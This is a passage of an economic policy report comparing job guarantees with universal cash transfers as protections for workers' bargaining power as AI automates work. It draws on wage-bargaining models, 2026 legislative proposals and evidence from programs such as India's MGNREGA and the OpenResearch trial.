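# Job Guarantees and Universal Cash Transfers as Protections for Human Bargaining Power Under Automation

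## The two policies and the programs that test them

A job guarantee is a standing public promise of paid work, at a set wage, to every eligible person who asks for it. A universal cash transfer is a regular payment to every member of a population, with no income test or work requirement. Universal basic income (UBI) is the best-known form. Economists and campaigners have debated both policies for decades, mostly as remedies for poverty and unemployment. If artificial intelligence (AI) eliminates many jobs, people will lose wages, and they may also lose leverage over employers who need their labor and governments that need their taxes and cooperation. This report compares how well the two policies would protect that leverage.

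This power is partly individual and partly collective. A worker's fallback is what they live on without a private job, and a tolerable fallback gives them exit power, the ability to refuse or leave a bad job. Withdrawal power is the collective ability to stop work until they get a hearing, which people have when their absence would harm an employer or a government. Cash clearly helps with exit, but its effect on withdrawal is much less obvious. A public job helps with withdrawal only if someone would be worse off without the work.

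### The promise of a job

The modern job guarantee descends from a proposal by the American economist Hyman Minsky that government act as "employer of last resort". In ordinary public hiring, a legislature fixes the number of posts and applicants compete for them. Minsky's scheme instead fixes the wage and lets the number of workers vary. When private firms lay people off, those who want work join the public payroll, and public spending rises without anyone having to vote for a stimulus. When firms recover, they hire people back by offering something better than the public wage, and the public payroll shrinks. Minsky's aim, quoted in Tcherneva's *After the Wreckage* (2026), was "to divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment". The work still has to be useful to somebody, but it does not have to make money.

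Pavlina Tcherneva, an economist at the Levy Economics Institute of Bard College, first supported a job guarantee as an economic stabilizer. She argued that a standing pool of public workers would keep prices steady better than the usual practice of tolerating some unemployment. She still holds that view but now thinks it understates the policy's value. Her 2026 version is a permanent labor standard. Every guaranteed job would carry a wage floor, Medicare, Social Security, free public childcare and two weeks of paid leave, rising with experience. The workers would staff care, housing, transport and other services that markets overprice or do not supply. She has also dropped her earlier view that the program should stay as small as possible.

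Tcherneva's example is an Uber driver who is offered a public job with regular hours and full benefits, perhaps running a local meals-on-wheels program. She argues that every company that treats its drivers as independent contractors would then have to improve its own offer. Minsky's pool would have had some of this effect through the wage alone. Tcherneva extends it to schedules, leave and health cover, where she thinks employers now make most of their savings at workers' expense.

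The broader a job guarantee is, the harder it is to distinguish from the ordinary public sector. Tcherneva concedes that no clear line separates the two, and she sees no need for one. For bargaining power, though, it matters whether workers are entitled to a job or can only apply for one. In a public works program, the government creates jobs but limits them by number, place or eligibility, so officials can turn applicants away. A worker who isn't sure of getting a public job cannot safely tell a private employer that she is leaving.

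Workfare is even less like a job guarantee, although it can look similar because the same people may be doing the same work. Under workfare the state makes work a condition of a benefit, so anyone who refuses the work loses the income, which leaves claimants with less room to refuse anything. A wage subsidy goes to the employer. For example, the think tank American Compass proposes paying US employers about $10,000 a year when they create formal trainee positions. The proposal appears in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of policy proposals that the AI company put together with outside economists. Such a subsidy may well create jobs, but employers still choose whom to hire, and a person no employer hires gets nothing.

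### The promise of an income

Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, describes UBI as a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, whatever their employment status or wealth. The network, an international association of basic income supporters and researchers, adds in its own definition that the money goes to individuals. This matters because a payment to a household goes to whoever controls the household's money, so a wife who wants to leave a bad job or a bad husband may not have access to it.

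Targeted cash goes only to people below some income line or in some category, such as parents or the unemployed. It costs far less than a universal transfer that pays each recipient the same amount. Its weakness as a fallback is that an official has to decide who qualifies, and a recipient who earns more may lose it.

A negative income tax can leave people with exactly the same money as a universal payment, although it looks like targeted cash. The tax office sets a guaranteed amount G and a rate t, and pays a person with earnings Y the difference, G − tY, until that difference reaches zero. Suppose G is $12,000 a year and t is 40%. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $20,000 gets $4,000, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000. If the government instead sends everybody $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 40%, the person who earns $20,000 receives $12,000, pays $8,000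 in tax and ends up $4,000 ahead, as before.

A universal payment and a negative income tax differ in timing. When a worker quits her job, the universal payment is already arriving that week. With a negative income tax, the tax office first has to find out that her earnings have fallen, so she may have to file a form, wait, and deal with an official who disagrees. A fast enough tax office could narrow that gap, but the two designs are equivalent only in their annual totals, not in the week she quits.

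A resource dividend distributes the proceeds of a common asset. Alaska's Permanent Fund, for example, invests surplus oil money and pays all Alaskans once a year. The payment is universal and has no work requirement, so it counts as a universal cash transfer. But the size of a dividend depends on the fund, not the cost of living, so it can be far too small to let anyone refuse a job.

### The programs

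The evidence on both policies comes from programs that governments and charities set up for other purposes, usually to relieve poverty or counter an economic slump. Eight of them come up repeatedly in the comparison.

| Program | Place and period | Who could take part | What it offered | How close to the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGNREGA (rural employment guarantee) | India, law of 2005, until July 2026 | Rural households | 100 days of paid work a year per household | A guarantee in law, with a cap and for rural areas only |
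| Works Progress Administration (WPA) | United States, 1930s | Unemployed people, as far as places allowed | Wages on public projects | Public works |
| Jefes y Jefas de Hogar | Argentina, early 2000s | Heads of household | Pay for work, much of it in community projects | Public works, partly on a job guarantee model |
| Marienthal job guarantee | Austria, 2020s | Long-term unemployed people in one town | A paid job | A guarantee, on the scale of a pilot |
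| Permanent Fund dividend | Alaska, ongoing | All residents | A yearly payment that varies | Universal, but not a living income |
| 2010 cash transfer | Iran, from 2010 | Households nationwide | Regular cash as the state cut subsidies | Close to universal at the start |
| GiveDirectly basic income trial | Kenya, since the 2010s | Residents of selected villages | Cash from a charity for a fixed term | Universal inside those villages |
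| OpenResearch trial | United States, early 2020s | About 1,000 low-income people | $1,000 a month for three years | Targeted and temporary |

Few of these programs are true job guarantees or truly universal. India's comes closest to a job guarantee at national scale because the law gave rural households a claim to work, but the 100 days were shared among a household's adults and so could only supplement other income. (India's parliament has since replaced that law.) Marienthal offers a fuller guarantee to far fewer people. The WPA and the Argentine plan provide evidence about the effects of large-scale public employment, but less about the effects of a standing right to it. Among the cash programs, Alaska's and Iran's reached whole populations. The OpenResearch payments of $12,000 a year were large enough to affect someone's choice of job, but they went only to people with low incomes.

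The trials' size and length also limit what they can show. About 1,000 recipients are too few to change what employers across a labor market have to offer, so OpenResearch could observe how individuals behaved with a better fallback but not what happens when everybody has one. A recipient who knows the money will stop after three years also has good reason to keep a job that a lifelong payment might let her leave.

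Job programs have a different problem, which Tcherneva attributes to politics. She writes that governments almost always gave them too little money, cut their funding partway through and designed them to be temporary. A disappointing program therefore doesn't settle whether a permanent guarantee would work. But if governments nearly always do this, anyone deciding how far to rely on a guaranteed job should treat that risk as part of the policy.

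In Argentina, some of the same people experienced both approaches. Tcherneva reports that the government later steered women out of the jobs and toward cash transfers, and that the women preferred the jobs. She is not a neutral source, because officials based the plan partly on a proposal from her own circle of economists at the University of Missouri–Kansas City and the Levy Institute. She also says that the plan ended too soon for anyone to study its long-term benefits. The preference she reports may reflect the size of the payment, the company of other people or the habits of the local labor market. Still, it counts against the assumption that people would always take the money if they could have it without the work.

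### The debate in late 2026

US figures did not show mass unemployment from AI by the end of 2026. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, but it fell because people stopped looking for work. The labor force had shrunk by a million people over the year. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly wages rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hourly wage bought less than it had a year earlier.

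Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" and judged the country to be at or very near full employment. But Tcherneva had argued in April that it was nowhere near, because under true full employment firms would have to bid wages up. The November figures favor her on wages, since inflation had outrun pay over the year. One year of data does not establish the cause, but it does show that real wages can fall while unemployment is low, which weakens the case for using the unemployment rate as a measure of workers' power.

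Employers attribute some of their layoffs to AI. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) cites a figure from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of 87,000 such job cuts in the US between January and May 2026. The count relies on the reasons companies give, and a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. It also leaves out people who were never hired because software did the work. The 87,000 cuts equal about 9% of the past year's fall in the labor force, which is enough to drive a political debate but too little to show how the labor market will look in ten years.

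Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts reintroduced a resolution in September for a federal job guarantee. The resolution says what Congress should do but would not itself create any jobs. Under the guarantee, every adult would have an enforceable legal right to a job, with federal funding and local administration, according to her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026). Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) puts the pay at no less than $25 an hour, or $52,000 for a full-time year. Pressley's office describes unemployment as "surging," which is hard to reconcile with a national rate near 4%, though she also points to the position of Black workers, which the national rate does not show.

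A more modest bill, the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, would start with a pilot. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman introduced it in the U.S. Congress in February, and Senator Cory Booker leads the effort in the Senate. Like Tcherneva, the sponsors argue that employers can offer less when many people chase the same jobs, and that a public alternative would force them to offer more, according to *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*, a notice from NJFAC, a campaign group for full employment. A pilot could test whether local governments can find useful work for people quickly, but it would have trouble testing the wage argument, which needs a program large enough for employers to notice.

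The most developed recent case against relying on cash comes from Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama. In *On AI*, an essay of November 20, Sperling (2026) argues that policy should aim for full employment. He objects that UBI and similar policies undervalue what people get from work besides money and neglect the role of full employment in raising wages and giving workers power. He also argues that they would probably crowd out spending on new jobs and that they miss the chance to create those jobs in care and other neglected services. The objection about worker power bears most directly on the comparison here. The crowding-out claim is a forecast about budgets, and a government with large new revenues from AI might fund both cash and jobs.

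Sperling relies on the example of the New Deal. In 1933, with unemployment at 24.9%, Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks to the unemployed could cost much less than housing, feeding, transporting and supervising them in work programs. Roosevelt chose the work programs anyway, partly because he thought taxpayers would keep supporting people who were contributing something. Sperling adds that men who served in one of these programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This is encouraging evidence for public jobs, but it does not show that they work better than cash, because the New Deal had no comparison group of similar men who received checks of the same value.

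Full employment and a job guarantee are also different commitments, although their supporters overlap. Full employment is a target for the whole economy, and a government can miss it without breaking a promise to any particular person. A job guarantee gives each person a claim to a job that they can press against the state. Someone who has been out of work for two years in a town whose plant has closed gets little from full employment if the jobs are elsewhere.

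Proposals for cash have shifted from a fixed basic income toward a share in AI's profits. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that a 5% annual dividend would give each American more than $1,000 a year, roughly a twelfth of the $1,000 a month that OpenResearch gave its participants. To match OpenResearch's payments at the same payout rate, the fund would need to hold around $80 trillion. Because the fund would own half the companies' stock, it would bear half of any loss in their value, and the dividend would presumably shrink too, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear such losses and not the federal government.

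Elon Musk wants something much bigger, a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid in federal checks, which he called the best response to unemployment from AI in an April post (The Washington Times, 2026). He did not say how high the income would be or exactly who would receive it. The newspaper took him to mean payments to people displaced by AI, which would not be universal. Musk expects no inflation because he thinks machines would produce goods faster than the government created money. Widerquist (2026), a sympathetic reader, allows in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that this prediction could come true, but calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

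Other AI executives attach more conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks long-term income support for a large part of the workforce will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, and suggests funding it by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May that he no longer considers fixed cash payments enough on their own and would rather give people an ownership stake (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). All of these men run companies that would face less public resistance if people expected a check, which is a reason to look closely at the size and security of what they offer but doesn't make the offer wrong.

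### Partial and full automation

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different futures. Under partial automation, machines do many tasks, but human labor still adds value that employers will pay for. Under full automation, machines do nearly all tasks for less than people need to live on. Suppose a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for $3. No employer will pay a clerk more than about $3 for that hour, however good she is. If she needs $15 an hour to live, she can no longer make a living from the job, even though she can still do it. Full automation is the point at which this is true of almost every job. Until then, machines do some tasks badly or expensively, and employers have to pay people who can do them.

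Forecasts range widely between these two states. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. Her forecast describes only partial automation with a painful reshuffling of jobs, but it was enough for Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who had been wary of basic income, to say that the question deserves serious consideration. Musk expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. Anthropic sorts its policy ideas by the severity of the disruption. It lists training and tax reform for nearly any future, help for displaced workers and possibly taxes on automation if wages and jobs fall measurably, and public stakes in AI if the change is fast and drastic. Its nine categories do not include a public job guarantee.

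The source of the money could also change over time. In the same collection, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that a tax on AI output sold to people might work while people remain the main consumers. If AI systems began to use much of the economy's resources, they think taxes on computing hardware might work better. Job guarantees and cash transfers would then depend on the government's ability to tax a small number of companies instead of millions of wages.

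Tcherneva's Uber driver shows why the choice between a job and an income may depend on whether the company still needs drivers. While it does, it has to beat the offer of a decent public job nearby or lose people. A large enough monthly payment also puts pressure on the company, because the driver can hold out for longer. Once self-driving cars cost the company less than a wage the driver can live on, it no longer matters to the company whether she leaves. She may still have her public job or her monthly payment, and either could keep her comfortable, but she can bargain only with the government that provides it.

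## How a guaranteed job or a guaranteed income changes a wage bargain

Workers use exit power when they quit and withdrawal power when they strike. The two are easy to confuse because both involve stopping work. *Exit strategy or exit trap* (Birnbaum and De Wispelaere, 2021) distinguishes them using the political theorist Alex Gourevitch's description of strikers as "quitting the work but not the job".

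A worker can quit without coordinating with anyone. If a warehouse packer has another offer, her manager has to weigh a raise against the cost of replacing her, even if her colleagues don't know about the offer. A strike takes coordination, because if only one packer out of two hundred stops working, the parcels still go out.

Both policies could help strikers a little. Cash keeps arriving when wages stop, much like strike pay, and a guaranteed job gives a striker somewhere to go if her employer fires her. *Jobs for All*, an essay addressed to socialists, argues that workers with a guaranteed job could quit as freely as people with a basic income and could also strike. It questions how someone living on cash without a wage would put pressure on anyone. That is a fair question about people who live on cash alone, because they would have no employer to strike against. But most people who received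 a basic income today would also have jobs, and they could strike with the cash to live on.

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere list three conditions for a believable threat to quit: the legal right to leave, a reasonable chance of a comparable or better job, and enough income to cover the gap between jobs. A basic income meets only the third. A guaranteed job also provides an income, and if the work is decent and close to home, it meets the second condition too.

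### The bargain in numbers

Economists often model a wage negotiation with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side's gain is the difference between what it gets from a deal and what it would have if the talks failed. Under this rule, the wage is the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the chosen wage leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal.

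Suppose a worker adds y = 200 a day to an employer's revenue. If they fail to agree, she earns z = 20 a day from odd jobs, which she would have to give up to take the post. The government also pays her b in cash whether she works or not. At a wage of w, she gains (w + b) − (z + b) = w − z, so the cash cancels out, and the employer gains y − w. The product of these gains, (w − z)(y − w), is largest when w is halfway between z and y, so the wage is 110 however large b is. A guaranteed job paying 60 would replace the odd jobs as her fallback, raising z to 60 and her wage to 130, even if she never took the public job.

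It is hard to believe that cash makes no difference at all. It would mean that a woman with a fortune coming in every month bargains no harder than one with an empty fridge. The trouble is the assumption that an extra 20 is worth the same to both of them. A common correction measures a person's satisfaction by the logarithm of income, so that each doubling counts equally and going from 20 to 40 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. The employer, who has many workers and plenty of money, still counts each unit the same. The quantity to maximize becomes

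[ln(w + b) − ln(z + b)] × (y − w),

and the wage that maximizes it satisfies

(y − w) / (w + b) = ln[(w + b) / (z + b)].

Solving by trial and error gives a wage of about 83 with no policy. This is well below 110 because a worker who would otherwise have 20 is anxious to settle. Cash of 40 raises the wage to about 93. A guaranteed job paying 60, with no cash, raises it to about 119.

Both policies leave her with 60 if the talks fail, but the guaranteed job raises her private wage much more because she has to give it up when she accepts the private one. A private wage of 60 would therefore gain her nothing, and the employer has to offer well above that. With the cash transfer, she keeps the money when she takes the private job, so a wage of 60 would leave her with 100. Since that is far more than she would have if she refused, the employer can negotiate a lower wage.

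The guarantee raises her wage more, but the cash policy raises her total income more, to 133 compared with 119 under the guarantee. Of the 51 she gains from the cash policy, 40 comes from the government and 11 from her employer. Under the guarantee, her employer pays the whole gain of 36, and the government pays her nothing as long as she stays in the private job. The cash total ignores taxes, and she gains less if her taxes fund part of the payment.

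A cash payment raises the wage much more for a worker who has almost no other income. If the odd jobs brought in 1 a day instead of 20, the wage with no policy would be about 42, and the same payment of 40 would raise it to about 77.

So far the example has left out the time and effort that work takes, which makes the guaranteed job look better than it is. A person can live on cash and stay at home, but to get the 60 from a public job she has to go to work. Suppose that any full-time job, public or private, is tiring enough that she would take it only if it left her with at least one and a half times the income she could have without it. Suppose also that the odd jobs take her hardly any effort.

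| Policy | Income if the talks fail | Wage, ignoring effort | Wage, counting effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 83 | 94 |
| Cash of 40 | 60 | 93 | 115 |
| Guaranteed job at 60 | 60 | 119 | 119 |

Most of the guaranteed job's advantage over cash disappears once the effort of working is counted. Effort doesn't change the result for the guaranteed job, since the worker would be working either way, but it makes staying at home on a cash income of 60 a much better alternative. If the work is unpleasant enough that she would need about 1.6 times the income to accept it, cash leads to a higher private wage than the guaranteed job does. On these assumptions, supporters of basic income are right that it would force up pay for unpleasant jobs in particular.

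Nash's rule describes two people who negotiate, but many badly paid workers cannot. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere point out that employers usually offer precarious jobs on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Such an employer will offer the lowest wage the worker would accept. If effort is ignored, that wage is 20 with no policy, 20 with the cash and 60 with the guaranteed job. If effort is counted as before, it is 30 with no policy, 50 with the cash and 60 with the guaranteed job. The job guarantee therefore has its clearest advantage when workers have the least say over their wages and the work is not very burdensome.

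In all these cases, the wage rises because the worker would lose other income by accepting the private job. An unemployment benefit of 60 would have the same effect as a public job at 60, or a larger one if we count the effort the public job requires. But unemployment benefits seldom protect someone who wants to leave a job. As Birnbaum and De Wispelaere note, a worker who quits can lose her claim to unemployment insurance, young and casual workers often have too few contributions to qualify, and payments may take weeks to start. A universal payment and a true job guarantee would both avoid the first two problems.

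### When a machine can do the job

If a machine can do the same work for m a day, the employer can run it when the talks fail and keep 200 − m. Hiring the worker instead gains the employer only m − w, so m replaces y in the formula and sets a ceiling on the wage, as the $3 machine did for the clerk. At m = 100, ignoring effort, the wage is about 51 with no policy, 56 with cash and 79 with the guaranteed job, each at least a third lower than without the machine.

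The ceiling also limits how much a strike can cost the employer. When the worker earned 83 and nothing could replace her, a one-day stoppage cost the employer 117. When she earns 51 and a machine is available at 100, a stoppage costs at most the difference of 49 a day, plus the expense of getting the machine running.

Once m falls below 60, the two policies have very different effects. Nobody will leave a guaranteed job at 60 for a private one that pays less, unless the private job is more pleasant, so private hiring for this work ends. At m = 50, the employer uses the machine and the worker takes the public job. With cash of 40 instead, she might still take the private job at a wage of about 34, for a total of about 74. Private hiring would continue until the machine cost less than the 20 she could earn from odd jobs. But if the work is as tiring as in the table, she will refuse anything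 under 50 and stay at home, while someone who enjoys the work may keep doing it.

Paul, Darity and Hamilton warn in *Why we need a federal job guarantee* that a basic income could subsidize bad jobs by letting low pay and missing benefits persist. The formula does not show cash pushing down the wage of the worker on 34, but it does show why she might accept a wage she could not otherwise live on. If many people can do that, more jobs of this kind will survive. Philippe Van Parijs, a philosopher and leading advocate of basic income, counts this as a benefit, because people could afford to choose badly paid work that they find rewarding. One person may feel trapped in a job at 34 while another enjoys it. A guaranteed wage of 60 ends that job for both, which protects the first person but takes away work the second enjoys.

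### Whether firms would automate less

Neither policy gives an employer a reason to keep people on when a machine is cheaper. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will automate more than is good even for their own profits, and that a basic income would not change that incentive.

They argue that each layoff costs firms some sales, because workers spend part of their wages on what firms sell, but that most of the lost sales fall on competitors of the firm that made the layoff. In their illustration, scaled to a wage of 100, AI does a task for 30 and saves the firm 70. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of her lost wage from other jobs or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the one that laid her off bears only 5 of that. Handing a task over to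 AI also has a cost, which rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest. Each firm keeps automating until that cost reaches 65, its saving of 70 minus its own lost sales of 5, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35%.

Even knowing all this, each firm does best by automating 65% whatever the others do, so a promise among the seven to hold back would not last. A basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount, employed or not. Each firm sells more, but the increase is the same whether or not it replaces another worker, so it still automates 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task would work, and with these numbers the right tax is 30.

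This is a theoretical result about one industry of identical firms making a single decision, and it uses no data on actual layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that it should not be read as a verdict on all forms of basic income, and that displacement on the scale the model needs has not yet appeared. Wages are fixed in the basic version of the model, and in an extension they fall as firms automate. For bargaining power, the main gap is that wages never respond to the basic income itself, which is the effect the wage bargain above was meant to capture.

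Including that effect makes the problem worse. If cash or a guaranteed job raised the wage from 100 to 110, and AI still cost 30, each firm would automate nearly 75% of its tasks. Any policy that raises pay makes AI cheaper by comparison, so the guaranteed job, which raises the wage more in most of the cases above, carries more of this risk.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model can be used to infer how a job guarantee would differ from a basic income, though they do not examine a job guarantee themselves. A public wage goes only to people without a private job, so it replaces part of the pay lost in a layoff. If laid-off workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, the industry would lose 20 in sales per layoff. Firms would automate slightly more, at about 67%, while the level best for them collectively would rise from 35% to 50%. A job guarantee, like a payment made only to displaced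 workers, would therefore make automation less harmful without slowing it down.

Ava Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School, suspects in *Beyond Redistribution* that basic income would encourage automation, because firms could replace workers more aggressively if they knew the state would support those workers. The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* would not respond this way, because their former workers' hardship affects them only through lost sales. Liu's point is more about politics. The public may object less to layoffs if the people laid off have an income, and a government that is already paying compensation may not ask who decided to automate. She offers no measurements, and a guaranteed job could reduce public objections just as much.

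### The power to say no

In *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, the philosopher Karl Widerquist (2011) bases his case for cash on freedom, whether or not it raises anyone's wage. He defines freedom as the effective power to accept or refuse active cooperation with other people. He wants a line between a free person and an unfree one, like the line between a citizen and a serf, whereas most theories treat freedom as a matter of degree. He argues that whoever controls the food and shelter a person needs can make her do almost anything, whatever her legal rights.

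In the prologue to *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, Widerquist (2013) imagines a small casino standing alone on open land. The games are unfair, but anyone who dislikes them can live off the land outside. Years later, casinos own all of Nevada. A newcomer can choose which casino to work for, but she has to work for one of them, and every owner can truthfully say that nobody is forcing her to work for him. In *Debating Basic Income*, Calnitsky (2017) finds the same complaint in Marx, who wrote of workers free to choose their employer and equally free to go hungry.

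The usual objection to a basic income is that people who live on it without working take advantage of those who work. Widerquist replies that an able-bodied person could once have fed herself by hunting or farming, but governments and owners have since claimed all the land, and the payment compensates her for keeping off it. This argument does not settle how large the payment should be. If the land could support only a few hunters, it is not obvious that each of millions of people is owed a modern living for losing access to it. Widerquist bases that amount on what people need to be free.

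A job guarantee would not satisfy him. He describes people without property as having to work for "a property owner or a government", and the guarantee only adds a government job to their options. *Jobs for All* answers that a right to work, like other rights, forces nobody to use it. That is true for someone with savings or a working husband. Someone with neither, and no other benefit to claim, can refuse every private employer, but she must then take the public job or go hungry, and the public manager can treat her as someone who cannot quit.

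How much a basic income helps a worker depends on its size. Widerquist's argument applies only if the payment covers basic needs. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere expect governments to settle on something smaller, and they doubt that a smaller payment would make a threat to quit believable. A worker who leaves can lose pension rights and insurance, and a spell without work can put off future employers. Taking a better job in another town may mean losing a grandmother's help with childcare. People also value the company and standing that come with a job. Employers know all this, so they can dismiss the threat. A guaranteed job would remove most of these obstacles if it offered full benefits in the same town, but very few if it was poorly paid and an hour away.

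Birnbaum and De Wispelaere also warn that a basic income might leave workers weaker than before if it replaced other protections. Van Parijs himself argued in 1992 that a basic income would make minimum wage laws less justified. In the worked example, cash of 40 with take-it-or-leave-it offers left the wage at 20, and only a minimum wage would keep it higher. Giving up the minimum wage in exchange for the cash could therefore be a bad trade. But this objection is to a deal politicians might strike, and it doesn't apply to a payment added on top of existing protections. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere also acknowledge that people who use the money to leave the labor market may raise wages for those who stay by making workers scarcer.

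Gourevitch accepts that a basic income would probably reduce some of the worst abuses, since a worker who can leave has more room to challenge a manager. But he argues that the law would still let the manager decide whom to hire, where to put the plant and how to organize the work, and that one person's resignation changes none of those rules. He also fears that people who have learned to bargain for themselves will see less reason to organize. And he thinks workers would first need a strong movement to win a payment large enough to threaten employers, so their power would come from that movement.

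Managers do not use every legal power they have, and a manager whose staff keep leaving has a reason to ask them what is wrong. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere note that the threat of leaving often gets a complaint heard, and that some employers will fix a problem before anyone makes the threat. But individual exit cannot easily win things that workers can only have together, such as a safer production line or a say in which machines to buy. If a worker quits over the production line, someone else takes her place on it. This criticism applies to a public job as well as to cash, because a worker who uses the job as a fallback is also leaving individually, and the private manager keeps the same legal powers.

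### A public wage floor and the threat of dismissal

Supporters of a job guarantee say it would change employment terms for everyone, including workers who never threaten to quit. Paul and colleagues call it a de facto wage floor. They argue that the effective minimum wage in the United States is zero, because that is what people earn when nobody hires them. An ordinary minimum wage law sets what employers must pay the people they hire but does nothing for those they turn away, whereas a standing offer of a public job covers both groups.

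Their proposal, first published in 2017, would pay at least $23,000 a year, rising to an average of $32,500, with health insurance and a pension. They compare it with basic income plans of around $10,000. If these are the real alternatives, the worked example favored basic income by giving both policies the same fallback of 60. Part of the gap reflects a choice about how widely to spread the money, since a basic income goes to everyone and a public wage goes only to people who take the jobs.

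Paul and colleagues put the annual cost of a job guarantee at about $750 billion for 15 million unemployed workers, against $2.7 trillion or more for a basic income. They describe the saving as orders of magnitude, but it is closer to a factor of four. Their estimate also leaves out workers who would quit private jobs for the guaranteed ones. If the public offer is good enough to make private employers raise their pay, some workers whose employers don't will move to the public payroll. The guarantee can be cheap if most employers match the offer quickly, but nobody can promise that they will.

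Tcherneva compares the guarantee to public schools, libraries and the mail, which give everyone access to a service and an alternative to private suppliers. A public job can also compete with private jobs on hours and benefits, which a minimum wage does not set. She does not expect the guarantee to be enough by itself, so she also wants industry-wide wage bargaining and stronger enforcement of labor law. The floor also has the weakness that appeared at m = 60. An employer can respond to a better public offer by buying the machine instead of improving the job, and more employers will do so as the machine gets cheaper.

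In a 1943 article in The Political Quarterly, the Polish economist Michał Kalecki explained why employers might oppose full employment even though the extra public spending would increase their sales. Under permanent full employment, he wrote, "the 'sack' would cease to play its role as a disciplinary measure", a passage quoted in *Jobs for All*. The journal's *Rediscovering Kalecki* explains that losing a job means little if another is easy to find. Kalecki expected business to favor more limited measures, such as help for private investment.

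A 1945 bill in Congress would have made full employment a legal right in the United States. It would have required a yearly estimate of the jobs needed and obliged the federal government to make up any shortfall. *Jobs for All* recounts how the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Farm Bureau Federation campaigned against it, and the guarantee never became law. The essay contrasts this with billionaires' support for basic income, and concludes that cash threatens employers less than guaranteed jobs do. The contrast is some evidence for that conclusion but not proof, because businesses may also oppose a program over its taxes or its competition for staff, and the small payments that billionaires have endorsed are not the ones Widerquist has in mind.

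In the worked example, cash weakens the threat of dismissal more than the essay suggests. Dismissal costs the worker about three quarters of her income with no policy, 55% with cash, and half with the guaranteed job, so the two policies weaken the threat by similar amounts relative to her income. Neither removes it. Kalecki was describing an economy in which a dismissed worker quickly finds another job much like the last one, whereas the public job here pays 60 to someone who was earning 119.

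His employers also wanted discipline because they needed the work done. A firm that can run a machine for 15 a day doesn't need to threaten workers with dismissal, and it has little reason to oppose either policy except the taxes that pay for it.

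## Evidence on bargaining power against employers

In the worked example, a public job paying 60 raised the private wages of people who never took it, while cash usually raised them by less. Economists have looked for both effects in real labor markets. The most direct evidence would be a change in private wages. Another sign is a change in the reservation wage, the lowest wage a person will accept. A worker with more exit power should also leave a bad job sooner and take longer to accept another.

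Hours of work are harder to interpret without data on pay and conditions. Mureithi reports that people in the OpenResearch trial worked only 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week, and takes this as an answer to those who say cash makes people unwilling to work. But if recipients stay in the same jobs with the same pay and conditions, the cash has not given them much bargaining power. Hours could also hold steady because employers improved jobs before anyone left, in which case pay or conditions should have improved.

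The number of people with a better fallback also matters, because trials that pay scattered individuals are too small to change what employers offer. The Indian studies provide more evidence about wages mainly because they cover whole districts.

### Rural wages in India

India introduced MGNREGA in phases, so some rural districts had the program while others were still waiting for it. Imbert and Papp (2015), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, compared how wages and employment changed in the two groups. They found that the program raised private wages and reduced the time people spent working for private employers. This crowding out is part of how a public job raises private pay, because a farmer who loses laborers to a public worksite has to offer more to get them back.

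Imbert and Papp also worked out the gains separately for richer and poorer households, and the poor gained a lot from the rise in private wages. Employers pay for that rise, so households that hire more days of labor than they sell lose from it. These are large landowners above all, but also small farmers who need extra workers at harvest.

This comparison assumes that wages in the two groups of districts would otherwise have moved together. The government did not choose the early districts randomly, so other differences between them could have affected wages. The districts still waiting also had some public works. Imbert and Papp describe in their appendix an older national jobs program that spent 35 billion rupees a year from 2004 and ran until 2008. Their estimates therefore compare the new guarantee with more limited schemes, and may understate the effect of public jobs compared with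 none.

Other estimates also suggest that India's employment guarantee raised wages, but they vary in size, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of them. A World Bank paper, *Short-term effects of India's employment guarantee program on labor markets* (2016), used a national panel of households surveyed in 1999/2000 and 2007/08, and attributed a 10-point wage increase to the program. Estimates from monthly farm wages in 209 districts suggest that it added 4.8% a year to the growth of real daily pay, mostly in some states and during the farming season.

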